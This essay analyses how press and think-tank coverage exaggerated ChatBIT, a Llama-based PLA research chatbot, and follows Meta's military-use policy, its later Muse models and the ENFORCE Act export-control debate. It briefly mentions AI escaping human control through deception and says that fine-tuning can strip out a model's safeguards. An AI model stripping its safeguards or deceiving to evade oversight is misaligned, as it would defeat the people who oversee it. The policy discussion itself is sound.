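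The evidence shows only that ChatBIT beat, by a few points on a measure of word overlap, a chatbot that had once scored 92% as high as ChatGPT in a test graded by GPT-4. Nobody has shown that a university team with 100,000 dialogues brought a free 13-billion-parameter model to 90% of GPT-4's level. The difference matters to the argument over open weights, because if the team had done so, keeping the best models closed would have protected very little, and Llama would have been a serious help to the PLA.

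### From research paper to deployed system

The claim about ChatBIT's status also grew in repetition, partly because the verb "use" is ambiguous. AMS researchers certainly used Llama, in that they helped make a chatbot out of it. But a reader who learns that China's military uses Llama will picture officers typing questions into it at headquarters, and there is no public evidence of that.

Pomfret and Pang mostly avoided the ambiguity. They wrote in their headline that "Chinese researchers" had developed a model "for military use", and in their opening sentence they referred to "potential military applications". Nover was just as careful to identify the users in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. Later headlines began to omit the researchers. The subject of The Decoder's headline, *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, was the military,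 though the article correctly describes a project by researchers.

Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back* made stronger claims. The full headline says China's military "Makes Full Use" of Llama 2, and the line below it says the PLA is "using Llama 13B for military applications". The article's text is closer to Reuters and quotes the passage about uses the researchers meant to explore in future, but it omits the caveat that the researchers had not specified whether ChatBIT was in service. It also strengthens the claims about the other two papers. Reuters reported that Llama "had been used" for police work, while Gizmodo wrote that a model had "already been deployed". Gizmodo also described the AVIC researchers, who had run a simulation, as "using Llama 2 for war".

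A picture caption in Asia Times said that China "has just developed a weaponized version of Meta's AI". "Weaponized" suggests something much more finished and dangerous than a chatbot that can describe what the US Army Research Laboratory does, though the word has some basis, since good intelligence can help an army choose its targets.

The exaggeration was already present in Jamestown's analysis, so careless headline writers were not solely responsible for it. Besides using "deployed" in a section heading, Cheung wrote in his introduction that American technology "is being deployed as a tool to enhance the PRC's military modernization". In his summary he described ChatBIT as apparently successful in demonstrations "in which it was used in military contexts", but the only demonstrations he described in the body were the two sample questions. A journalist who read only the summary would reasonably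 have concluded that the PLA had tried ChatBIT in the field.

The clearest error is in *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. It says American forces were getting permission to use Llama "at least five months after" the PLA "already had a Llama-derived model deployed". The five months run from June 2024, when the ChatBIT paper came out, to November, when Meta announced its exception for the US military. The essay thus treats the paper's publication date as the date the PLA deployed the model. It is otherwise sober, calling Llama 13B "not particularly powerful" and expressing more concern about what Meta might release later.

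Opponents of new restrictions also repeated the stronger version. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* defends open-weight models and correctly identifies the base model as Llama 1. Yet it opens by stating that Chinese researchers had used Llama "for military purposes last year", which presents a 2024 paper as military use in 2023. Opponents had little reason to check, because they were arguing that such an old model could not matter much, and that argument was equally strong whether or not the PLA had ChatBIT running.

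By 2025 the claim had reached academic writing. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national language models, lists ChatBIT next to Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built for US national security customers. According to the survey, ChatBIT "has been utilized for open-source intelligence" and for simplifying military communication. Listing the two together makes ChatBIT, a research prototype, look like the Chinese counterpart of a commercial product.

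*ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, July 2025), a commentary for readers in Singapore, describes ChatBIT as a model the Chinese team had "unveiled" and designed to support battlefield intelligence and operational decisions. "Designed" is a defensible description of what the researchers hoped for, but "unveiled" overstates a seven-page article in a Chinese journal, and the commentary does not mention that the model's status was unknown. Acen links to the Reuters story and, nearly nine months after it appeared, still repeats its mistake of giving the base model as Llama 2 13B. Reuters had removed that detail from later versions.

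The best evidence on whether the PLA has adopted such tools comes from Haver, who concluded in 2025 that the PLA had "likely procured generative AI for intelligence purposes" and that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese models. These judgements about the armed forces as a whole make it more believable that Chinese intelligence analysts now use such tools, but they do not show that ChatBIT was one of them.

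## Meta's reply and the opening of Llama to US defence agencies

### What Meta told Reuters

Meta's Molly Montgomery told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was unauthorised. An unnamed Meta spokesperson said the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was "irrelevant" when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States on AI.

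Meyer printed a longer and slightly different version of the statement in Fortune. In that version, the trillion dollars is for surpassing the United States "technologically", which could include chips, telecoms and aircraft as well as AI. Neither version gives a source for the figure or the years it covers. Meyer's version also includes a claim, missing from the Reuters story, that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American companies.

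That claim is the best part of Meta's defence. Under NTIA's test of marginal risk, a military laboratory gained little from Llama if it could have downloaded an equally good Chinese model, whatever the size of China's budget.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same argument more bluntly. He said that Chinese scientists were "very much on top of things", particularly in computer vision but also in language models, and that they "don't really need our open-source LLMs" (Analytics India Magazine, quoted in Arnold, 2024, *Meta, AI, and the US Military*).

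He was probably right that they did not need Llama. Meta warns in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 mainly on English and expects weaker results in other languages, so Llama was a slightly odd choice for a chatbot that answers in Chinese. Still, the Beijing team chose it, as did researchers at the aircraft manufacturer AVIC. Presumably they found something useful in it, even if only the many free tools and tutorials available for it.

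Meta was wrong to say "single" even on the evidence in the Reuters story, which described work with Llama 2 on radar jamming and a separate article on policing. "Outdated" was fair, since Llama 3.1 had been out for three months. But anyone in Beijing could also download Llama 3.1, and Meta had no way to ensure that the next military paper would use an old version.

Montgomery's reply and the spokesperson's are compatible, since a use of Llama can be both forbidden and harmless, but neither does much to support the other. Montgomery treats the policy as a safeguard, and Meta also told Reuters that it took measures to prevent misuse. Yet Meta acknowledges in the FAQ that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a Llama model once somebody has downloaded it. The policy did not stop ChatBIT, so any reassurance has to come from the claim that ChatBIT didn't matter. And if Llama makes no difference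 to a foreign army, then forbidding that army to use it mostly protects Meta's reputation and legal position.

### What Meta announced on 4 November 2024

The following Monday, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, and to the private companies that support them. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister of Britain, made the announcement in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*.

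He named fourteen partners. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Databricks and Snowflake sell cloud computing and data services. Accenture Federal Services, Deloitte and Booz Allen are consultancies that do a lot of government work. Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Anduril and Palantir are defence contractors. Scale AI prepares training data and adapts models for customers.

Much of the work Clegg described was office work. Oracle was building a system on Llama to process aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could diagnose faults faster and get aircraft back into service. Lockheed Martin had put Llama into its "AI Factory" for writing code, analysing data and improving business processes. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting the models on secure clouds for sensitive government data, while IBM was bringing them to national security agencies that run their own data centres. Deloitte's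 examples were in education, energy and small business, not defence.

Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama for national security teams, to help with "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* identifies the product as Defense Llama, built on Llama 3. ChatBIT's developers hoped eventually to use their model for very similar work, and they also used fine-tuning, though Scale AI started from a much better model. Meyer said the Chinese project was "kind of" what Meta was now letting American contractors do, only without permission.

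Meta called Llama irrelevant to the PLA on Friday and useful to the US military on Monday. The two claims can be reconciled. American agencies would be using newer versions and are very unlikely to build intelligence systems on Chinese models, so losing access to Llama would affect them more than the PLA. But Clegg did not make this argument, and his post does not mention ChatBIT.

The US military also did not need open weights to get a capable language model. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, Anthropic was making its closed Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies at about the same time, through a platform that Palantir built and Amazon hosted. Open weights mainly offered control over the model.

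### An exception to a ban that stayed in place

NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta's existing policy still forbade military use, but that the company was making an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. A spokesperson confirmed that similar bodies in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get access. The countries named, which did not include Israel, share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance.

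Five months after announcing the exception, Meta repeated its ban on military, warfare and espionage uses in the policy for Llama 4. In its FAQ, Meta now tells government agencies, their partners and anyone else who wants to use Llama for a prohibited purpose to email a detailed request. Meta says it will consider these requests case by case, so in effect it decides which armed forces may use Llama.

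NDTV reported that Meta would not control how US agencies or its partners used Llama. The spokesperson said countries were responsible for deploying AI ethically and in line with international law. Clegg wrote much the same, and pointed to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and many of its allies have endorsed.

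The exception removed only a legal obstacle, since an engineer at Lockheed Martin could already have downloaded Llama 3.1 as easily as a researcher at the AMS. Until then, the ban must have restrained American contractors, whom Meta could sue, much more than it restrained China's armed forces.

### Clegg's case for an American standard

Clegg devoted most of his post to the future of open-weight models. As these models improved and more people adopted them, he expected the world to settle on a common open standard, as it had with the operating systems Linux and Android, "whether the United States engages or not". The standard would then become part of infrastructure, manufacturing, finance and online commerce around the world. China was investing heavily in its own open models. Clegg concluded that America should want American models to win, and that wide use of them, including by the US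 government, would help.

Meyer thought the post was perhaps mainly an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one, and counted thirteen uses of the term "open source" in it. Meta also stood to gain commercially. On its earnings call on 30 October, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the more Llama became the industry standard, the more improvements to it would "flow back to all of our products" (Meta, 2024). Clegg's argument could still be sound even though it serves Meta, so it needs checking on its merits.

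The argument depends mainly on the comparison with Android, which isn't a very good one. A program written for Android will not run on an iPhone, so every new app makes it harder for users and developers to leave. Language models take in text and produce text, so a developer who has built a service on Llama can often move to another model by changing a few lines of code and rewriting some prompts. Fine-tuned versions and specially tuned hardware make the move harder, but it is still far easier than replacing an operating system. If switching is easy, an early lead in adoption won't last unless the models stay better than their rivals, and it matters less which country's models people use in a given year.

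Another problem is that a global standard is available to everyone. If Meta had persuaded the whole world to build on Llama, that would have included Chinese arms manufacturers. Accepting Clegg's reasoning therefore means accepting cases like ChatBIT in exchange for American influence. That may be a reasonable trade, especially if the PLA gains as little as Meta said. But Clegg's post is vague about what the influence consists of. He wrote of digital infrastructure "rooted in democratic values and safeguards", though a foreign army with the weights can train out whatever values or safeguards Meta puts in.

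### Whether Meta was reacting to Reuters

The Reuters story appeared on a Friday and Clegg's post the following Monday, and some outlets inferred that the post was a response to the story. Gizmodo's headline was *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America After China Militarized Its AI Model*. TweakTown wrote in *Meta gives US government its powerful AI after China took it* that Meta had "seemingly responded" to the reports.

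Meta almost certainly began the programme before the Reuters story. Two days before it appeared, Zuckerberg told investors on the earnings call that Meta was working with the public sector "to adopt Llama across the US government". *Meta is pushing for the government to use its AI* (Heath, 2024) reported the remark the same day. Meyer pointed out that fourteen partnerships would be a lot to put together in a couple of days. Clegg's wording also suggests an earlier start, since he was "pleased to confirm" the arrangement and described work Lockheed Martin had already done with Llama.

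However, Zuckerberg's remark on the earnings call does not show that Meta had already decided to lift the ban for the military, because he spoke of government in general and did not mention defence. Reuters had also put its questions to Meta before publishing. The date it sent them is not public, but Meta must have known about the story for somewhat longer than three days, and possibly before the call.

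The story could still have affected when Meta made its announcement and how Clegg framed it. Deccan Herald cited two people with knowledge of the company who said that Meta's executives had been worried about harsh regulation of open models and that the Reuters report had heightened those fears. Meyer also thought the announcement was partly motivated by the sort of reaction the story had provoked. This fits the post, which presents American open models as the way to stay ahead of China.

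Meta may instead have chosen the date because of the presidential election, which took place the next day. NDTV noted that Donald Trump had suggested he might put Zuckerberg in jail, and that the announcement could help Zuckerberg build relationships with elected officials. A show of patriotism would have been useful to Meta that week even without the news about ChatBIT. Most likely, Meta had been preparing the exception for some time, and the Reuters story gave it a reason to publish quickly and to talk about China. Only internal documents could show how much each motive mattered.

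### Later government users

In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, announced an arrangement to make Llama easier for all federal agencies to adopt. Because the weights are free, the agency had no price to negotiate, and its job was to check that Llama met federal requirements. In the same month Meta extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union. The exception had at first applied to five countries, and it now covered most of America's main military allies.

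By then Meta had released the last Llama. Agencies that had built on the models could keep using their copies indefinitely, an advantage over a service that the supplier can shut down. But they could not expect a better Llama, and it was no longer clear that Meta would publish the weights of its next models.

### Meta's move to closed models and partial return

Zuckerberg had signalled the change in a public letter of July 2025 on "personal superintelligence", his term for AI beyond human ability that serves each individual's goals. He wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. TechCrunch summarised the practical meaning in its headline, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* (2025).

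On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark*. The model was closed, which *Life After Llama* described as a pivot away from the open-weight strategy. *Life After Llama* also noted that Muse Spark led on some medical and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks by itself. Clegg's argument for open American models applied at least as well in April 2026 as it had in 2024, so the national interest was evidently not the deciding factor when Meta closed its best model.

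Meta then partly changed course again. Constantin (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*, reported that Zuckerberg told the Financial Times in July 2026 that banning Chinese models was "not an effective solution" and criticised rivals who wanted controls. On 10 August he published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe, and proposes a balance of power as the foundation of safety. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, read this as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. She also quoted his view that American open models should be the best in the world, and that this required Washington to remove the hurdles holding them back.

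Clegg had made much the same recommendation in 2024, when Meta was in a stronger position. He described China as a competitor trying to leap ahead in open models. By 2026, Nolan wrote, open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting "uncomfortably close" to the best American systems, and Zuckerberg was presenting Meta as the challenger. She suspected that Meta, whose recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, was also looking for momentum and a political argument to win government support.

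Along with the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model distilled from the larger Muse Spark, meaning it was trained on that model's outputs. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists its compressed size as under 20 gigabytes, smaller than LLaMA-13B uncompressed. The card also includes Meta's own comparison with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Muse Glimmer did better on seven of twelve tests of agentic work and coding, and Qwen did better on the other five. These results support what Meta's spokesperson told reporters in 2024 about China's open models. A Chinese laboratory that could not get Muse Glimmer would lose very little by using Qwen.

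Meta now also uses this reasoning in its safety assessments. One part of the card covers the risk that the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Muse Glimmer on all six tests of relevant knowledge. Using what amounts to NTIA's marginal-risk test, with Kimi K3 as the baseline, Meta concluded that releasing Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because stronger models were already available.

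Zuckerberg had promised a larger release. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks". Meta published the weights a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms in its title that this was the promised model.

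Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, about 63 times as many as the Llama inside ChatBIT. The model uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it runs faster than its size suggests, and it fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because of its open release and reported strong safeguards. It also pointed developers to software for further training, which can undo such safeguards.

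Meta kept its promise, but Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model by the time the weights came out. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company had recently launched the more advanced Muse Wonder and wanted to keep it proprietary. In late 2026, Meta was selling access to its strongest model and giving away the one below it.

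Muse Glimmer, the smaller release, comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, including a military one. The model card rules out illegal uses, including those that break trade rules, and refers to a separate usage policy, but the licence itself contains no ban on military use like Llama's. If PLA researchers built a model like ChatBIT on Muse Glimmer, Meta would have a harder time calling it unauthorised, as Montgomery did in replying to Reuters.

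## The call in Congress for export controls and the ENFORCE Act

### The first reactions

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives took Llama's role in ChatBIT seriously, though Meta had called it irrelevant. Michael McCaul of Texas led the Foreign Affairs Committee, which is responsible for export-control law. He posted on X that China's Communist Party was "exploiting U.S. AI applications like Meta's Llama for military use". According to Meyer, who quoted the post in Fortune, McCaul said this showed the need for his bill, the ENFORCE Act, to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

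The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also posted about the story on X. On 8 November it published a full statement from its chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, titled *Moolenaar: China Co-opted Meta's AI Platforms for Military Advances* (2024). He was responding to the Jamestown analysis rather than the Reuters report. The committee introduced ChatBIT as a platform "supporting the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with real-time intelligence", though there is no public evidence that it ever did this. Moolenaar said that China was "weaponizing our open-access technology" to tip the global balance of power, which is a strong claim to make about a research prototype. He asked for a "critical reassessment" of how America protects its technology but did not mention the ENFORCE Act, although he was one of its original sponsors.

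The ENFORCE Act was already six months old when the news about ChatBIT came out. McCaul used the news to argue for a measure he already wanted.

### Why export rules miss published weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US licensing system for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. An American company that wants to send a controlled item to China has to apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS can refuse. Most of BIS's authority to do this comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

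Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations do not apply, with some exceptions, to unclassified software or technology that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include libraries, subscriptions open to anyone and unlimited distribution at a conference. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog traces this exclusion for published information to the free-speech principle that people should have access to information. The exclusion was still in force in August 2026, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

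Weights that anyone can download seem to fit this description, but Llama's licence raises a doubt. In a letter to McCaul's committee, the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, and three other groups warned that a model released with limits on its use might not count as published. But the rule concerns restrictions on passing software along, while Llama's terms mostly restrict how people use it, so Llama 2 and Llama 3 probably qualify. Commerce has not tested this interpretation. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* noted in 2026 that open-weight models had so far avoided export restrictions.

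The first LLaMA, the likely basis of ChatBIT, is a harder case because Meta offered it only to approved applicants, so it was not published in this sense until somebody leaked it. But even software that the regulations cover needs a licence only if a specific control applies, and in 2023 there was no general control on model weights.

McCaul complained mainly about that second gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) says that BIS could stop exports of advanced chips but had no clear authority over the AI systems that companies train on them. A leading American company could therefore sell its most powerful model to China without applying for a licence. This concern is about closed models, which companies sell, and has little to do with weights that a company gives away to everyone.

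Commerce later used the existing law more broadly than the summary suggests it could. In January 2025 it issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight models. In June 2026 it cited the 2018 act and the current regulations as grounds for restricting models from Anthropic (Mayer Brown, 2026).

### What the bill would have changed

McCaul introduced the bill on 8 May 2024 with Moolenaar and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Susan Wild of Pennsylvania. Its full name was the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act. ProPublica's *H.R.8315* lists eleven cosponsors in all, seven Republicans and four Democrats.

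As introduced in Congress in 2024, the *ENFORCE Act* would have let the president require Americans to get a Commerce Department licence before exporting a "covered artificial intelligence system". The bill's definition of an AI system expressly includes model weights. The president could also have required a licence for other activities that might support the development or use of a covered system, wherever the American was working. The committee's summary gives the example of security checks before an American laboratory collaborates with one linked to China's military. That power would have applied to the joint research that William Hannas pointed to in the Reuters story.

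An AI system would be "covered" if it performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so. Safeguards would not exempt it. The bill gives three examples of such risks:

- making it substantially easier to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
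- escaping human control or oversight through deception.

A system would also be covered if people could reasonably expect it to have such abilities, for instance because it closely resembled a model that had unexpectedly shown them. The whole definition was interim. Within a year the commerce secretary would have to replace it, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy, and the bill put almost no limits on the new definition.

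The bill never mentions open or published weights. But it lets the president require licences even for "items that are not subject to control" under the existing act, and the obvious reading is that these could include published software. Publishing weights online would count as an export because it makes them available in China. Unlike a software seller, which can refuse Chinese customers, a company that publishes weights cannot keep copies from reaching China. If BIS refused a licence for China alone, the company could not lawfully publish the weights at all.

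Another clause changes a cross-reference in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The cross-reference is in an exemption for "informational materials", such as books and films, which the president generally cannot block under that law. The exemption does not cover material that export law controls, so a model that needed a licence under the ENFORCE Act would probably not have qualified for it. The summary presents the change as tidying up, since the old reference is to a repealed act.

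McCaul told his committee that the ENFORCE Act would let BIS design controls on "closed AI systems" without "affecting open-source models", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The text he had introduced contains no such limit, and in November he cited Llama, an open-weight model, as proof that Congress should pass the bill.

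### Whether it would have covered LLaMA-13B

One way to judge whether a model is powerful enough to regulate is to count the arithmetic operations that went into training it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The computer needs about two of them (a multiplication and an addition) to predict the next token, and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on about one trillion tokens, so the total is

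6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²² operations.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes this kind of threshold as a proxy for what a model can do. LLaMA-13B was about 1,300 times too small. The same calculation for Meta's later models gives these results:

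| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | How many times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 1,300 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 |

If the Chinese team's 100,000 dialogues came to 50 million tokens, fine-tuning added at most 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or only 0.005% of the computation used to train the original model. Even the largest Llama that anyone could download in November 2024 was below the threshold, but not far below, and Meta's next generation could easily have crossed it.

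However, the ENFORCE Act did not use this threshold or any other measure of size. SIIA's *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), a letter from a software trade association, points out that the bill took its definition from the one for dual-use foundation models in Biden's order. The sponsors left out the order's requirement of tens of billions of parameters, so a small model could be covered if it was dangerous enough.

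Vicuna, a model built on LLaMA-13B, got a basic question about the US Army Research Laboratory wrong. It is very unlikely that LLaMA-13B could guide a novice through making a nerve agent or break into a wide range of computer systems by itself, and fine-tuning it to answer military questions did not give it those abilities.

The three dangers in the bill are only examples, so Commerce could still have argued that helping the PLA to process intelligence is itself a serious risk to national security, and that the Chinese team's fine-tuning was the sort of modification the bill was meant to cover. But the bill also requires "high levels of performance", and a small gain in word overlap over another 13-billion-parameter chatbot does not meet that standard. Commerce would have had a better chance after the first year, when it could write its own definition.

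Meta released LLaMA-13B more than a year before McCaul introduced the bill, and the sponsors said at the time that it was not meant to apply retroactively. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control* says that BIS would get no authority over "existing systems", though the bill's text does not include this promise. In any case, a licence requirement in May 2024 could not have removed the copies already in Beijing.

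If Congress had passed the ENFORCE Act in 2022 and Commerce had somehow decided to cover LLaMA, Meta would have needed a licence to send the weights to an applicant in China. The person who leaked them on 4chan was already ignoring Meta's terms and might have ignored export law too, although the threat of prosecution is a stronger deterrent than those terms. The law would probably have affected Meta most, and the company might have guarded the weights better or shared them with fewer people.

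ChatBIT was a poor example for McCaul. He had told his committee that the bill left open models alone, in which case it would not have applied to Llama. Even if the bill did cover open models, the Llama model behind ChatBIT was too old and too weak to fall under it. The AVIC and NORINCO projects are not much better examples, since Llama 2 also came out before the bill and was not dangerous by the bill's standards. He could still have argued that the PLA would use a much more capable Llama in the same way, but that argument is about future models and would have been just as strong without ChatBIT.

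### Supporters

The sponsors were mainly concerned about future, more powerful AI systems. Krishnamoorthi warned of a "grave possibility" that AI could one day help someone carry out a cyberattack on the United States, and said the government could not currently keep such a system from China's military.

Outside Congress, the fullest defence is the Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (August 2024). It argues that the most advanced models will soon cost billions of dollars to train but, unlike a missile, almost nothing to move across a border. Such controls have a precedent, since America denied the Soviet Union sensitive technology for decades. The bill would make clear that BIS's authority extends to weights but would impose no controls itself, leaving the government to use that authority when it saw a need.

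The foundation also says that the bill covers only the most advanced systems. The bill's text contains no such limit, though the foundation's claim is a reasonable guess about how an administration would have used it.

City Journal's *Keeping American AI on the Cutting Edge* added that earlier export controls had slowed China's AI industry but had not gone far enough, partly because BIS's legal powers were limited. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on policy for new technologies, also backed the bill. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Renewal of House CCP Committee* reported that the group had asked Republican leaders to keep Moolenaar's committee going in the next Congress and had praised its leaders for supporting the ENFORCE Act, which would help stop China from "appropriating critical AI technology".

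### Opponents

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wrote to the committee on 16 May with "grave concerns". It expected licensing to delay American releases and give foreign companies an opening. It noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government advisory body, had recommended controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, not on models. SIIA wanted Congress to wait to see how the reporting system in Biden's order worked.

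SIIA's technical objection is weaker. It said that AI systems are "constantly learning and adapting", so a licence makes little sense for them. But a file of weights stays the same until somebody retrains it, which is why researchers could still build on a model from early 2023 a year later. SIIA's better point was that there were no agreed methods for measuring the risks the bill described. BIS would have had to decide which models were dangerous without a reliable test.

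The ACLU's letter followed on 21 May, co-signed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute. The groups wrote that the bill would let Commerce "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. This would make it harder for outsiders to check models for discrimination and would hold back scientific research that depends on cheap, adaptable models.

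The groups also thought that the bill might violate the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Whether weights are speech is much less clear. The letter cites an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that weights only give instructions to a machine. The groups replied that the bill covered whole AI systems, including their source code. That argument would matter less if BIS restricted only the weights and let companies publish the code.

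If a court did apply the First Amendment, the government would have to show that the danger was real and that the law was narrow enough to fit it. According to the letter, there was no evidence beyond speculation that AI appreciably increased the risk from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control. ChatBIT was evidence that Chinese military researchers would use an American model, but not that the model had increased any of those risks, so it gave the government little to use in response.

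The four groups asked Congress to add a sentence to the bill, or to the committee's report on it, directing BIS to make sure that the exclusion for published software includes open AI systems. They did not ask Congress to drop the bill. The added sentence would have turned McCaul's assurance about open models into an instruction to BIS. Without that instruction, developers had to trust that no future administration would use the power against them.

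Just Security repeated the warning after the Reuters story, saying the ENFORCE Act "could effectively prohibit" American developers from releasing open-weight models. "Could" was accurate, because the bill itself banned nothing, as its supporters said, but would have let a president ban open releases without going back to Congress, as its opponents said.

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay on ChatBIT says that Meta was lobbying against the bill because the government might use it to block future releases. The foundation supported the bill, so this account of Meta's motives comes from the other side of the debate, but it is consistent with what Meta had said before the bill existed. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) reported in March that Meta had told NTIA that a "restrictive approach" could let foreign technology become the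 global norm. Clegg made a similar argument that November.

### What became of the bill

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 May 2024 by 43 votes to 3. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, was a cosponsor.

FastDemocracy's *ENFORCE Act*, a record of the bill's progress, lists the committee vote as the last action. The full House did not vote on the bill, even after McCaul's appeal in November. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, nine weeks after the Reuters story.

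## The safety advocates' argument and the replies to it

McCaul wanted to keep American AI away from China. The safety advocates who took up the ChatBIT story fear more broadly that AI will help people cause mass deaths or will escape human control. They think publishing a model's weights makes both dangers harder to manage, because nobody can then monitor its users or withdraw it.

### What the advocates wrote

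In a short newsletter item on the story, the Center for AI Safety wrote that it is "prudent to assume" that America's adversaries and malicious actors will use any open-weight model. It concluded that developers should stop publishing weights once models begin to have militarily relevant abilities.

Nearly every current model is relevant to the military in the literal sense, because an intelligence office can use any model that summarises text well. On that reading, developers should publish almost nothing. The newsletter's staff probably had more dangerous abilities in mind. The next item in the same issue describes Big Sleep, a Google AI system that had found an unknown security flaw in SQLite, a database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release, but the newsletter warned that similar systems could also help attackers. An army would gain far more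 from the ability to find such flaws than from ChatBIT.

Shakeel Hashim, the journalist who edits Transformer, wrote on the day of the Reuters report that nothing suggested the Chinese tools, including ChatBIT, were good or useful, and that "they seem not to be". He still called them the "clearest sign yet" that China's military would try to weaponise Meta's best models for as long as Meta published them. The Chinese papers support that claim about the military's intentions. Hashim was less careful in the issue's summary line, where he wrote that the Chinese military "weaponises Meta's AI".

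The Foundation for American Innovation is closer to the China hawks than to the safety movement, but it made the most detailed case. In an essay of 5 November 2024, it called the PLA's use of Llama "not particularly concerning" because Chinese laboratories had largely caught up with models of GPT-4's generation. DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese model, already matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most tests. The foundation was worried about Meta's commitment to keep publishing bigger models indefinitely, which it called a "grave mistake".

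The foundation argued that each new generation of models needs thousands of the latest computer chips, which a company takes about two years to design, make and connect. Because US export controls covered those chips, it expected the American lead to grow. But if Meta published a model from the new generation, a Chinese laboratory could catch up "overnight" without acquiring the chips. The foundation also expected that generation to be useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI had recently rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the first of its models to reach that level.

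### Earlier warnings and polls

These arguments predated November 2024. When Llama 3.1 came out that July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the dangers of AI, wrote in *Llama Llama-3-405B* that Meta's terms forbade many uses but there was no reason to expect this to stop people overseas, "including in China". The Decoder cited a report the US government had commissioned earlier in the year, which proposed ending open releases of model weights.

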